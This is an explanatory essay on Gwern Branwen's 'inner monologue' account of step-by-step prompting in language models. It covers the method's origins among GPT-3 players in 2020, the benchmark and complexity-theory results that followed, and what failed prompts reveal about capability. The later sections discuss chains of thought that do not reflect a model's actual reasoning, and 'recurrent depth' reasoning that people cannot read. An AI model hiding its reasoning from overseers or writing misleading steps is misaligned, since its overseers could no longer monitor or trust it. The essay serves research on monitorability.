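# Gwern's "inner monologue": step-by-step prompting as evidence of hidden capability in language models

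## How GPT-3 users found step-by-step prompting, and who named it

In step-by-step prompting, the user leads a language model to write out the intermediate steps of a problem before it gives an answer. Most researchers call the written steps a "chain of thought", a name from a 2022 paper by researchers at Google. The writer Gwern Branwen calls them an "inner monologue". In July 2020, users of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 found that it could solve sums this way that it usually got wrong when they asked only for the answer. Gwern warned, based on such cases, that a failed prompt does not show that a model lacks an ability. This warning now matters to people who test AI systems for dangerous skills.

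Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent writer who publishes essays on AI, statistics and psychology on his own website. He had access to GPT-3 from June 2020, during a closed trial, and posted a large collection of its output online with advice on prompting. Most of that page concerned poetry, parody and fiction. Arithmetic was a side issue for him, and other people did the early arithmetic experiments.

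### Prompts, sampling and GPT-3's trouble with sums

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. It was a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt, and has no separate channel for commands. Someone who wants a French sentence translated into English has to write something that an English translation would naturally follow. A "few-shot" prompt puts several solved examples before the real question, while a "zero-shot" prompt contains none. Neither changes the model's parameters.

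At each step GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. If the model gives a token probability p, then at temperature T the software draws it with probability proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if the correct digit has probability 0.8 and a wrong digit has 0.2, the wrong digit comes up one time in five at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the software squares both numbers and rescales them, so the wrong digit comes up about one time in seventeen. Near T = 0 the software almost always draws the most probable token, which is why users turn the temperature down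 for questions with one right answer.

OpenAI's interface also let users read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities. The closer the value is to zero, the more probable the token. In the example, the values are about −0.22 for the correct digit and −1.61 for the wrong one. A user could therefore see how probable the right answer was before the software sampled a token.

Brown and colleagues (2020), the OpenAI team that built GPT-3, reported its arithmetic scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They wrote the problems in plain words and included solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, about 80% of the three-digit ones, roughly 25% of four-digit sums, and 9 or 10% of five-digit sums. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of expressions that combine three single-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Although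 these expressions use smaller numbers than the two-digit additions, each takes two operations, and the prompt left room only for the answer.

### AI Dungeon, July 2020

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game in which a language model continued the story from whatever the player typed. Paying players could choose a setting called Dragon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, so many gamers could use the model while OpenAI's own interface was open only to invited users. Some of them compared results on /vg/, a video game board on the anonymous forum 4chan. According to Gwern's note *Inner Monologue*, they found that the model failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but that they could get it to solve them by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

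Gwern's website also has an "inner monologue (AI)" directory, a reading list in date order whose earliest GPT-3 entries are these 4chan threads. In one, the players talk to Holo, the wolf goddess of the Japanese series *Spice and Wolf*. Another has a screenshot of arithmetic in a scenario with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The choice of characters was at least partly a joke, but the format was useful. When someone explains a sum in conversation, the working comes before the result, so a model that continues the conversation tends to supply the working. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, described the episode for general readers in an April 2026 article headlined "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'".

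On 17 July 2020 a Twitter user, kleptid, posted two similar experiments, also run in AI Dungeon. In one, kleptid had GPT-3 search for an answer by brute force, trying one candidate after another and checking each.

Zachary Robertson (2020) gave a much fuller account in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, taking the first number off the list, adding it to a running total, and repeating this on the rest. He began by asking GPT-3, in question-and-answer form, how to do this. One reply included taking an item out of an empty list, and GPT-3 produced a better procedure only after he asked how that could work. He then split the job between two sessions of the game, one that returned the first number and the rest of the list, and another that kept the total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9,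 12, 16 and 21, all correct, after Robertson had regenerated two replies that were not answers.

It is debatable how much of this was GPT-3's doing. Robertson steered the choice of procedure, carried the numbers between the sessions and corrected errors. In one exchange, GPT-3 gave 0 plus 4 as 5. In another, it gave 455 plus 38 as 483 and added a line about the carrying having gone well this time. A later attempt at 115 plus 23 ended at 1241. One reader commented under the post that people would tend to share the examples in which it is hardest to see how much work the human is doing, and others had trouble getting similar results from AI Dungeon. The post is therefore decent evidence that GPT-3 could carry out small steps once a prompt had isolated them, but much weaker evidence that it could have planned the steps unaided.

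The date of the post is uncertain. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a digest of Reisner's article, places it in September 2020. Gwern's list gives no day or month for it but puts it directly after the tweets of 17 July. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and said only that he knew of no earlier implementation.

Another user, blixt, used the method outside arithmetic the same year. In blixt's sample transcript, every answer begins with a remark in parentheses. For example, when the question is who was president of the United States in 1600, the remark is that the country did not yet exist, followed by the answer that the question makes no sense. blixt found this strategy helpful, but it is impossible to tell from a transcript alone how much it helped.

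### Gwern's part, and the date of the name

Early users of OpenAI's interface and of AI Dungeon discovered step-by-step prompting, and Gwern credits them in *Inner Monologue*. He describes his own role as having highlighted the result on his GPT-3 page, as something GPT-2 and earlier models could not do. He brought it to readers who did not follow 4chan, and he offered an explanation, that a model with no working memory can use its own output as one. He also gave it the name his readers use, "inner monologue".

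Gwern uses "inner monologue" more broadly than "chain of thought" was originally used. The term covers techniques such as few-shot prompts with worked solutions, staged dialogues, plain instructions and further training on texts that contain the steps. He thinks they work best on multi-step problems with one right answer, like mathematical word problems and programming.

It is hard to establish when Gwern first used the name. His directory dates the note to 2021, but the text describes the state of the field "as of 2023", so he kept revising it. He also edited his GPT-3 page after 2020. The phrase "inner-monologues" appears in the directory's titles for the 4chan threads of 2020, but those titles are in square brackets and read like descriptions that somebody added later. The earliest datable use of nearly the same words is by blixt, who wrote of GPT-3's "internal monologue" in 2020. There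 is no sign that either took the phrase from the other. It is an ordinary expression for silent speech to oneself, and other people used it too. The directory lists a 2021 paper by Liang and colleagues with "internal monologue" in its title and a 2022 paper on robot planning by Huang and colleagues titled *Inner Monologue*.

### From forum posts to measurement

The forum experiments entered the research literature in February 2021. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, observed that people had shared successful prompting methods mainly on blogs and social media. They called Gwern's survey of GPT-3's abilities the most comprehensive, and they credited Robertson and kleptid with dialogues that break mathematical problems into steps. They themselves recommended prompts that make a model break a problem down before giving a verdict. They also suggested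 framing a discussion as a conversation between a teacher and a student, because that implies the thorough explanation the user wants. The players had done something close to this with Holo.

The scores they reported, though, came from translating French into English. They compared prompts using BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with a human one. On the larger of their two models, a bare prompt with only the names of the two languages scored 33.3, while their reproduction of OpenAI's ten-example prompt scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6, and they concluded from the output that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story. On the smaller model, however, ten examples in OpenAI's format beat the bare prompt by 25.1 to 23.5, and OpenAI's published score with 64 examples, 38.3 for the larger model, was higher than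 any they obtained. Still, the layout of a prompt made a difference comparable to that of adding examples, and OpenAI's zero-shot scores had understated what the model could do.

Researchers were training networks on written working before GPT-3 existed. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 algebra questions with explanations in words and trained a network to produce the explanation before the answer. Nye and colleagues (2021) did something similar with large language models in *Show Your Work*, and called the space for the steps a "scratchpad". On one task, evaluating polynomials, a model they had trained for it scored 31.8% when it gave the result directly and 50.7% when it wrote out the working first. With few-shot prompts and no extra training, the scores were 8.8% and 20.1%.

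*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., January 2022) established the current name. Wei and colleagues wrote a small set of word problems, eight for most of their mathematical tests, and used them in two few-shot prompts. One prompt gave only the answer to each problem, and the other differed only in adding the solution steps, written in full sentences. They tested both prompts on five collections of mathematical problems, and on common sense and symbol manipulation, using models with a few hundred million to 540 billion parameters.

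One of the collections was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps. PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, improved its score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. The benefit appeared only in models with at least around 100 billion parameters. Small models gained nothing and sometimes did worse, because they produced fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues also had different people write the worked solutions in different styles, and every version led to higher scores than prompts that gave only the answers.

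Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022). They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model the question and its own response again, with a second phrase to prompt the final answer. The score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still scored higher on MultiArith, at 93.0%, but prompts with eight examples that gave only the answers scored 33.8%. The added sentence did not generally improve scores on tests of common sense.

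| Study | Model | Problems | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei et al. | LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Wei et al. | GPT-3, instruction-trained | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Wei et al. | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima et al. | GPT-3, instruction-trained | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima et al. | GPT-3, instruction-trained | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
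| Kojima et al. | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The GPT-3 in these rows is a later version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so the figures don't directly measure the base model that the players were using in July 2020. However, PaLM was a base model and gained just as clearly.

Kojima and colleagues also tried other wordings on MultiArith. One from Reynolds and McDonell, which asks the model to split the problem into steps, scored 72.2%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below using no added phrase. The forum posts could not supply this kind of evidence, because a player who shares a good dialogue has usually thrown away some bad ones, and readers can't tell how often the same prompt fails. The 2022 papers held the questions fixed, counted every answer, and repeated the comparison across tasks and model sizes.

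Accounts still disagree about who invented the method. Gwern regards the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers, and earlier work by the volunteer research group EleutherAI, as rediscoveries. Reisner describes the AI industry as copying a trick from 4chan. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates chains of thought to 2022, but the prompting trick dates from 2020, and only the name and the measurements date from 2022. Reisner's claim of copying is harder to support. Kojima and colleagues credit Reynolds and McDonell, who credit the AI Dungeon players, but Wei and colleagues built on the work of Ling and Nye, in which the steps came from training data. Companies have also added to the method by training reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write long chains of thought without a prompt that asks for them.

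## Why writing out the steps helps a model

GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer runs the text so far through the whole stack once, which is called a forward pass. Each layer works on results from the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations a pass can do in sequence, and this limit is the same for hard questions as for easy ones. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token, which the next pass reads as input.

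In *Inner Monologue*, Gwern says that writing out the steps makes up for a lack of memory. GPT-3 and PaLM have no "recurrent state" (an internal store that they update from one token to the next), so they have to use their own text as working memory. To answer 9 × (7 + 5) at once, GPT-3 has to add and multiply in a single pass. If it first writes that 7 + 5 is 12, a later pass only has to multiply 9 by 12.

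Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 did not write out steps unasked because a base model imitates its training text, where people rarely show their working. The model therefore tries to answer immediately and ends up guessing. This explanation fits the AI Dungeon players' success with fictional dialogues. But Gwern overstates the problem by calling an immediate answer "impossible" for such a network. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right without written steps, and newer models can do much more in one pass.

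### The toy model

Gwern supposes that a problem takes n steps, that each step succeeds with probability P, and that any error ruins the answer. The model then solves the whole problem with probability P^n. For five steps this is about 59% at P = 0.9 and 95% at P = 0.99, so a small improvement in each step makes a large difference to the result. Gwern thinks written steps raise P because each one is a smaller and more specific task than the whole problem. He suggests that getting the same improvement with a naive prompt might take a model of more than ten times the scale. He also uses this calculation to explain why small models gained so little, since at P = 0.5 all five steps succeed only 3% of the time.

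The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, but neither assumption is quite true. A model that misreads 10% of questions and otherwise makes no mistakes will solve 90% of five-step problems, not the 59% the formula predicts, because its errors are all on the questions it misreads. If a model with P = 0.9 corrects half its errors, the effective P is 0.95 and all five steps succeed 77% of the time. Correction matters more as chains get longer. Even at P = 0.99, a hundred-step chain with no correction succeeds only 37% of the time, so reasoning models with very long chains presumably correct many of their errors.

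The formula P^n also doesn't explain why writing helps, since it would apply equally well to a network that did all five steps internally. On a five-step problem, PaLM's improvement on GSM8K, from 17.9% to 56.9%, would correspond to P rising from about 0.71 to 0.89. To explain why P rises, we need the limit on how much work fits into one pass.

### What one forward pass cannot do

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they require as the input gets longer. One of its smaller classes, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. The circuits may get wider at a polynomial rate, and they may use gates that take a majority vote. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision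 can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers in one pass.

Tracking the positions of five cups in a row through a list of n rearrangements is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. It is an example of simulating a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state with each input. In general, that task is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. Under similar assumptions, one pass is not enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, or to solve systems of linear equations.

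Written steps change this, and the number of steps matters:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cup problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

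CoT(t) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve by writing t tokens, and TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TIME(t) is contained in CoT(t), and that CoT(t) is contained in TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input. A transformer that writes t tokens can therefore do at least t steps of ordinary computation, but not vastly more. They could not identify any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

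The proof of the first part uses a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that moves along it. The transformer adds up the head's past movements to find its current position, then looks for the symbol there in its own earlier tokens, which serve as the working memory Gwern described.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably could not solve otherwise. Li and colleagues (2024) proved that written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve "inherently serial" problems. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), these problems would otherwise need proportionally many layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still places essentially all known results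 for transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

Most of these limits depend on unproved assumptions. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Neither result refutes an assumption used here, and the second rules out one way that one of them could have failed. Merrill and Sabharwal argued that a linear number of steps is too few for some context-free languages (roughly, languages with nested grammar) unless a computer can parse all of them in about n² time. The best known parsing method takes about as long as matrix multiplication, so an exponent of 2 would have brought it very close to n². It is now known to take about n^2.25, although some other method could still be faster. There seems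 to be no proof or refutation of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the assumption that matters most, as of early December 2026.

The theory does not directly explain GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic. Multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰, so some transformer of fixed depth could do it in one pass for numbers of any length. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit and networks that exist in principle, which training may not find. GPT-3 may not have learned a way to multiply that fits into its layers, though it had learned the small steps that people use on paper.

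The theory complicates the idea that step-by-step prompting uncovers a hidden ability, because the prompting also gives the model more computation with which to use that ability. Suppose a model can't say where the cups are after a thousand moves, but gets it right when it writes the arrangement after each move. The prompt has revealed that the model could apply a single move and keep a record. But the model computed the final arrangement in the extra passes, rather than retrieving it from somewhere in the network.

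### How much models can do without written steps

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how well recent models do when they have to answer immediately. He collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. He avoided better-known collections because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on them without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggested it had memorised answers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and for the Claude models he began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to write the number next.

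Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems when it answered immediately and 90.6% when it had room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Without written steps, it therefore showed only about half of what it could do on this collection.

Greenblatt then added filler text, such as counting from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer, and the score rose to 51.0%. Repeating the problem five times gave 51.2%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about as well. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, ten repeats raised Opus 4.5 from 46.2% to 60.4%. On this arithmetic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained almost nothing from filler or repeats, and counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%.

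Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no intermediate results to read back, so it makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The ability to use filler is fairly new. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that models can do useful computation at the filler positions. Two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answered questions that required looking up facts, combining numbers or manipulating strings. When the experimenters copied a model's stored internal values at the filler positions from one question to another, the answer changed accordingly.

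Another way to express the limit is a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. According to Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimate a horizon of three minutes for frontier models without written steps. Greenblatt similarly found that Opus 4.5, with five repeats, solved about half the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 also estimated those times, so they are rough.

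### Whether the content of the steps matters

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory directly in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. They prove that if you replace a transformer's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. One of their tests was essentially the cup problem, restricted to 60 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right one time in 60.

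The experimenters trained small transformers, most with only four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote down every arrangement solved lists of every length. When the experimenters erased this record before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer without a record did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, though models with more layers could handle longer lists. These results are close to what Gwern's account would predict.

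He and colleagues also erased the chains of public reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, though some of that drop may be because these models don't normally answer without a chain. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and by then the order of its sentences no longer matters.

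Other experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse (Stechly et al., *Beyond Semantics*, 2025). Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. In another 2025 study, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60% of the steps written by public reasoning models had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematical questions.

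Kambhampati likens the written tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory. They fill the context with material that makes a correct answer easier to retrieve, and their literal meaning mostly doesn't matter. This is an alternative to Gwern's account and may well describe many tasks, but it can't fully explain why written steps help with long serial problems, because filler doesn't raise a transformer's limit on serial computation. Irrelevant steps need not hurt on a task the model could manage in one pass. On a harder task, the tokens have to carry intermediate results, though these can be in a form no human reader would recognise. The theorems of He and colleagues don't require the chain to be readable or truthful.

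So even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, those steps may poorly describe how it got there. William Merrill, who proved many of the results above, told Quanta that nothing guarantees that a model's written steps mean anything. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to write faithful chains. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would.

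### What reasoning training changed

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reasoning chains that end in correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this adds an ability or brings out one that the base model already had. Gwern's directory includes two 2025 papers on the question. Yue and colleagues ask in their title whether such training "really" adds reasoning capacity beyond the base model. Karan and Du subtitled theirs *Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think*.

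Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). Training that raises the rate from 2% to 80% makes a big practical difference, but it may not teach the model a new method. If the base model never solves the problem in many thousands of attempts, it is more natural to say that training added something. In either case, He and colleagues' limit applies. On strongly serial tasks, training can improve what the model writes, but it can't produce a model that does as well without writing. They saw the same dependence on written steps even in models trained with random rewards.

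Two of Gwern's claims are out of date. The first is that only models with more than about 80 billion parameters benefit from writing out steps, which fitted the evidence from prompting at the time. The reasoning models whose chains He and colleagues erased had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and they depended heavily on written steps. Small models can therefore benefit after suitable training, though this doesn't show that a clever prompt would have been enough for a small base model in 2020. The second is that models won't show their working unless a prompt steers them towards it. Gwern noted that training on step-by-step text had become standard by 2023, and reasoning models now write their steps by default.

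### Recurrent depth

OpenAI may also have weakened the premise that a model's only working memory is its text. The Information first reported on 1 September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that the company had used "recurrent depth" in GPT-6 Astra. Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so results can go back through the same layers without first becoming text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that OpenAI used the method for only part of the model, and that the method reduces the computing power needed for each prompt.

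OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, he replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. A fixed number of loops keeps the depth constant, so the theoretical limits still apply, although the model gets further before it needs to write, like the deeper networks in He and colleagues' experiment. The limits would stop applying only if the number of loops grew with the length of the problem.

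Several safety researchers were still alarmed, mostly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has much to do with hidden chains of thought. Measuring how much serial work a model can do without people being able to read it would make the argument less speculative. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which uses the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood wants AI companies to publish how much of this kind of reasoning their architectures allow.

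## What a failed prompt shows, and what it does not

On 17 July 2020, the day kleptid posted the brute-force experiment, Gwern tweeted a reminder to GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that most of the times GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so "the failure was mine". On his GPT-3 page, he argued that anyone who reports that GPT-3 can't do something should ask whether any prompt works, since one bad answer to the first prompt that comes to mind doesn't show that every prompt would fail.

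If "GPT-3 can do this" means that at least one prompt gets GPT-3 to do it, a single success proves the claim, but a failure doesn't disprove it because another prompt might still work. Gwern's wording resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A tester who finds no bugs has tried only some of the possible inputs.

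Gwern compares prompting a model to giving a child an IQ test. A child who fears or dislikes the psychologist can easily get a low score, but it is hard to get a high score by accident. The comparison works well for low scores, but a psychologist can usually ask a parent or teacher whether the child is capable of more, while GPT-3's users had little to go on except its output.

Gwern did accept that GPT-3 had real limits. Before blaming a failure on one of them, he would first rule out four other causes:

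- The context is too short. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, which limited how many instructions and examples a prompt could hold.
- The prompt is poor. OpenAI's own prompt left GPT-3 below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Gwern notes that better prompts raised the score above 70%.
- The tokens hide what the task is about. GPT-3 reads fragments of text rather than single letters or digits, and its arithmetic improved a lot when users put commas in long numbers.
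- The software draws a wrong token at random, although the model gave the right one a high probability.

### How much repeated failures can prove

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it gets a certain prompt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n. So after n straight failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. That upper limit is 3% after a hundred failures and 26% after ten (3/n is a little rough for small n). A single failure rules out only rates above 95%.

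This calculation assumes independent attempts. At temperature 0, a thousand runs of one prompt count as one trial, because they all give the same answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 could repeat the same wrong answer forever at this setting, even if it would nearly always be right when the software sampled several answers and kept the most probable one.

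The bound also applies only to the prompt that the tester used. If a tester picks 20 prompts at random from a collection and all of them reliably fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the prompts in the collection work. But nobody picks prompts at random from all possible prompts, and for Gwern's purposes one good prompt is enough.

A single success can prove just as little. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Searching for a good prompt makes this worse. If a user tries 1,000 prompts on the same ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will get a perfect score by guessing alone. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions corrects for this. A single success means more when the answer is hard to guess, such as the product of two three-digit numbers.

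The LessWrong post mainly warned that users were more likely to share lucky successes. The same commenter thought bad prompting was the bigger problem. Selective sharing can make a success rate of one in a hundred look like a certainty, but a bad prompt can make a model fail almost every time at a task it could almost always do.

### Parity

A LessWrong user asked whether GPT-3 could tell if a string of digits such as 10101001 contained an even or an odd number of 1s. Gwern gave it solved examples, with spaces between the digits so that tokenization would not hide them. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line, and its log-probabilities for 0 and 1 stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. He replied that GPT-3 could not do the task.

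This is better evidence than a batch of wrong answers, because it shows that sampling wasn't hiding a preference for the right digit. But it covers only prompts that ask for the answer immediately. Gwern later added that GPT-3 might manage parity if the examples wrote out a series of steps, an approach he called "somewhat cheating".

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested the same problem in the form of coin flips. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to work out whether it is still heads up. GPT-4-Turbo was right 56% of the time when it answered directly, barely better than guessing. Adding the five words "let's think step by step" raised its accuracy to 96%, and worked examples raised it to 99%. Accuracy with worked examples fell below 90% only when the problems reached 31 steps. GPT-4-Turbo is a much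 later model than GPT-3, so the experiment does not prove that GPT-3 could have done parity in 2020. It does show that a model can be near chance on a task with one prompt and nearly perfect with another.

### The dispute with Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in MIT Technology Review in August 2020 that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) contains all 157 tests behind the article. In most of them, GPT-3 had to continue a short story. In one, the narrator adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

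They also called these totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the tests to measure progress. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first in AI Dungeon, and dropped those it handled sensibly, keeping no record of them. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher who had access, ran the remaining prompts.

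Gwern saw this as a good example of his point. The prompts had all failed in AI Dungeon, yet GPT-3 solved about half of them when Summers-Stay used OpenAI's interface. AI Dungeon ran a version of GPT-3 with extra training on adventure stories, and it used settings that players couldn't see. AI Dungeon was clearly a poor guide to GPT-3, although some of the prompts would probably have succeeded there too on a second try. Settings also mattered within OpenAI's interface. In one story, the mother is in Barcelona and the father is in Tokyo when their child is born. GPT-3's continuation said the child was born in Barcelona at temperature 0, but in Tokyo at temperature 0.7.

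Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and counted between five and seven as correct. Rewording helped with some of the rest. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", a reasonable guess, since few Americans would mention that they speak English. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

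Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They reran 80 examples on the newer version and found 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Some answers had become worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. Davis and Marcus did agree that the bizarre answers had become rarer. Much stronger models have since replaced both versions, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

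The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied to Alexander that the particular strings were not important and that the problem was a general lack of reliability. A few examples can prove that GPT-3 makes mistakes about simple situations, just as a few examples can prove that some prompt works. The tests therefore support Marcus and Davis's claim about reliability. They are much weaker evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation that GPT-3 has no model of the world, because a system with a patchy model, or one imitating careless writers, could make the same mistakes.

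### "Yo be real"

GPT-3 also had a reputation for answering nonsense questions as if they made sense. When asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it replied that you use a sporgle. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, then wrote a prompt explaining that the AI answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense, and this worked on the questions he tried.

Arram Sabeti tested the idea more widely in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He reported that GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The second count is slightly generous. GPT-3 at first refused to explain how a hard drive works, apparently because both "how" questions in the prompt's examples were nonsense. Sabeti counted it as correct after he added two sensible "how" questions. He also left out eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including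 one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

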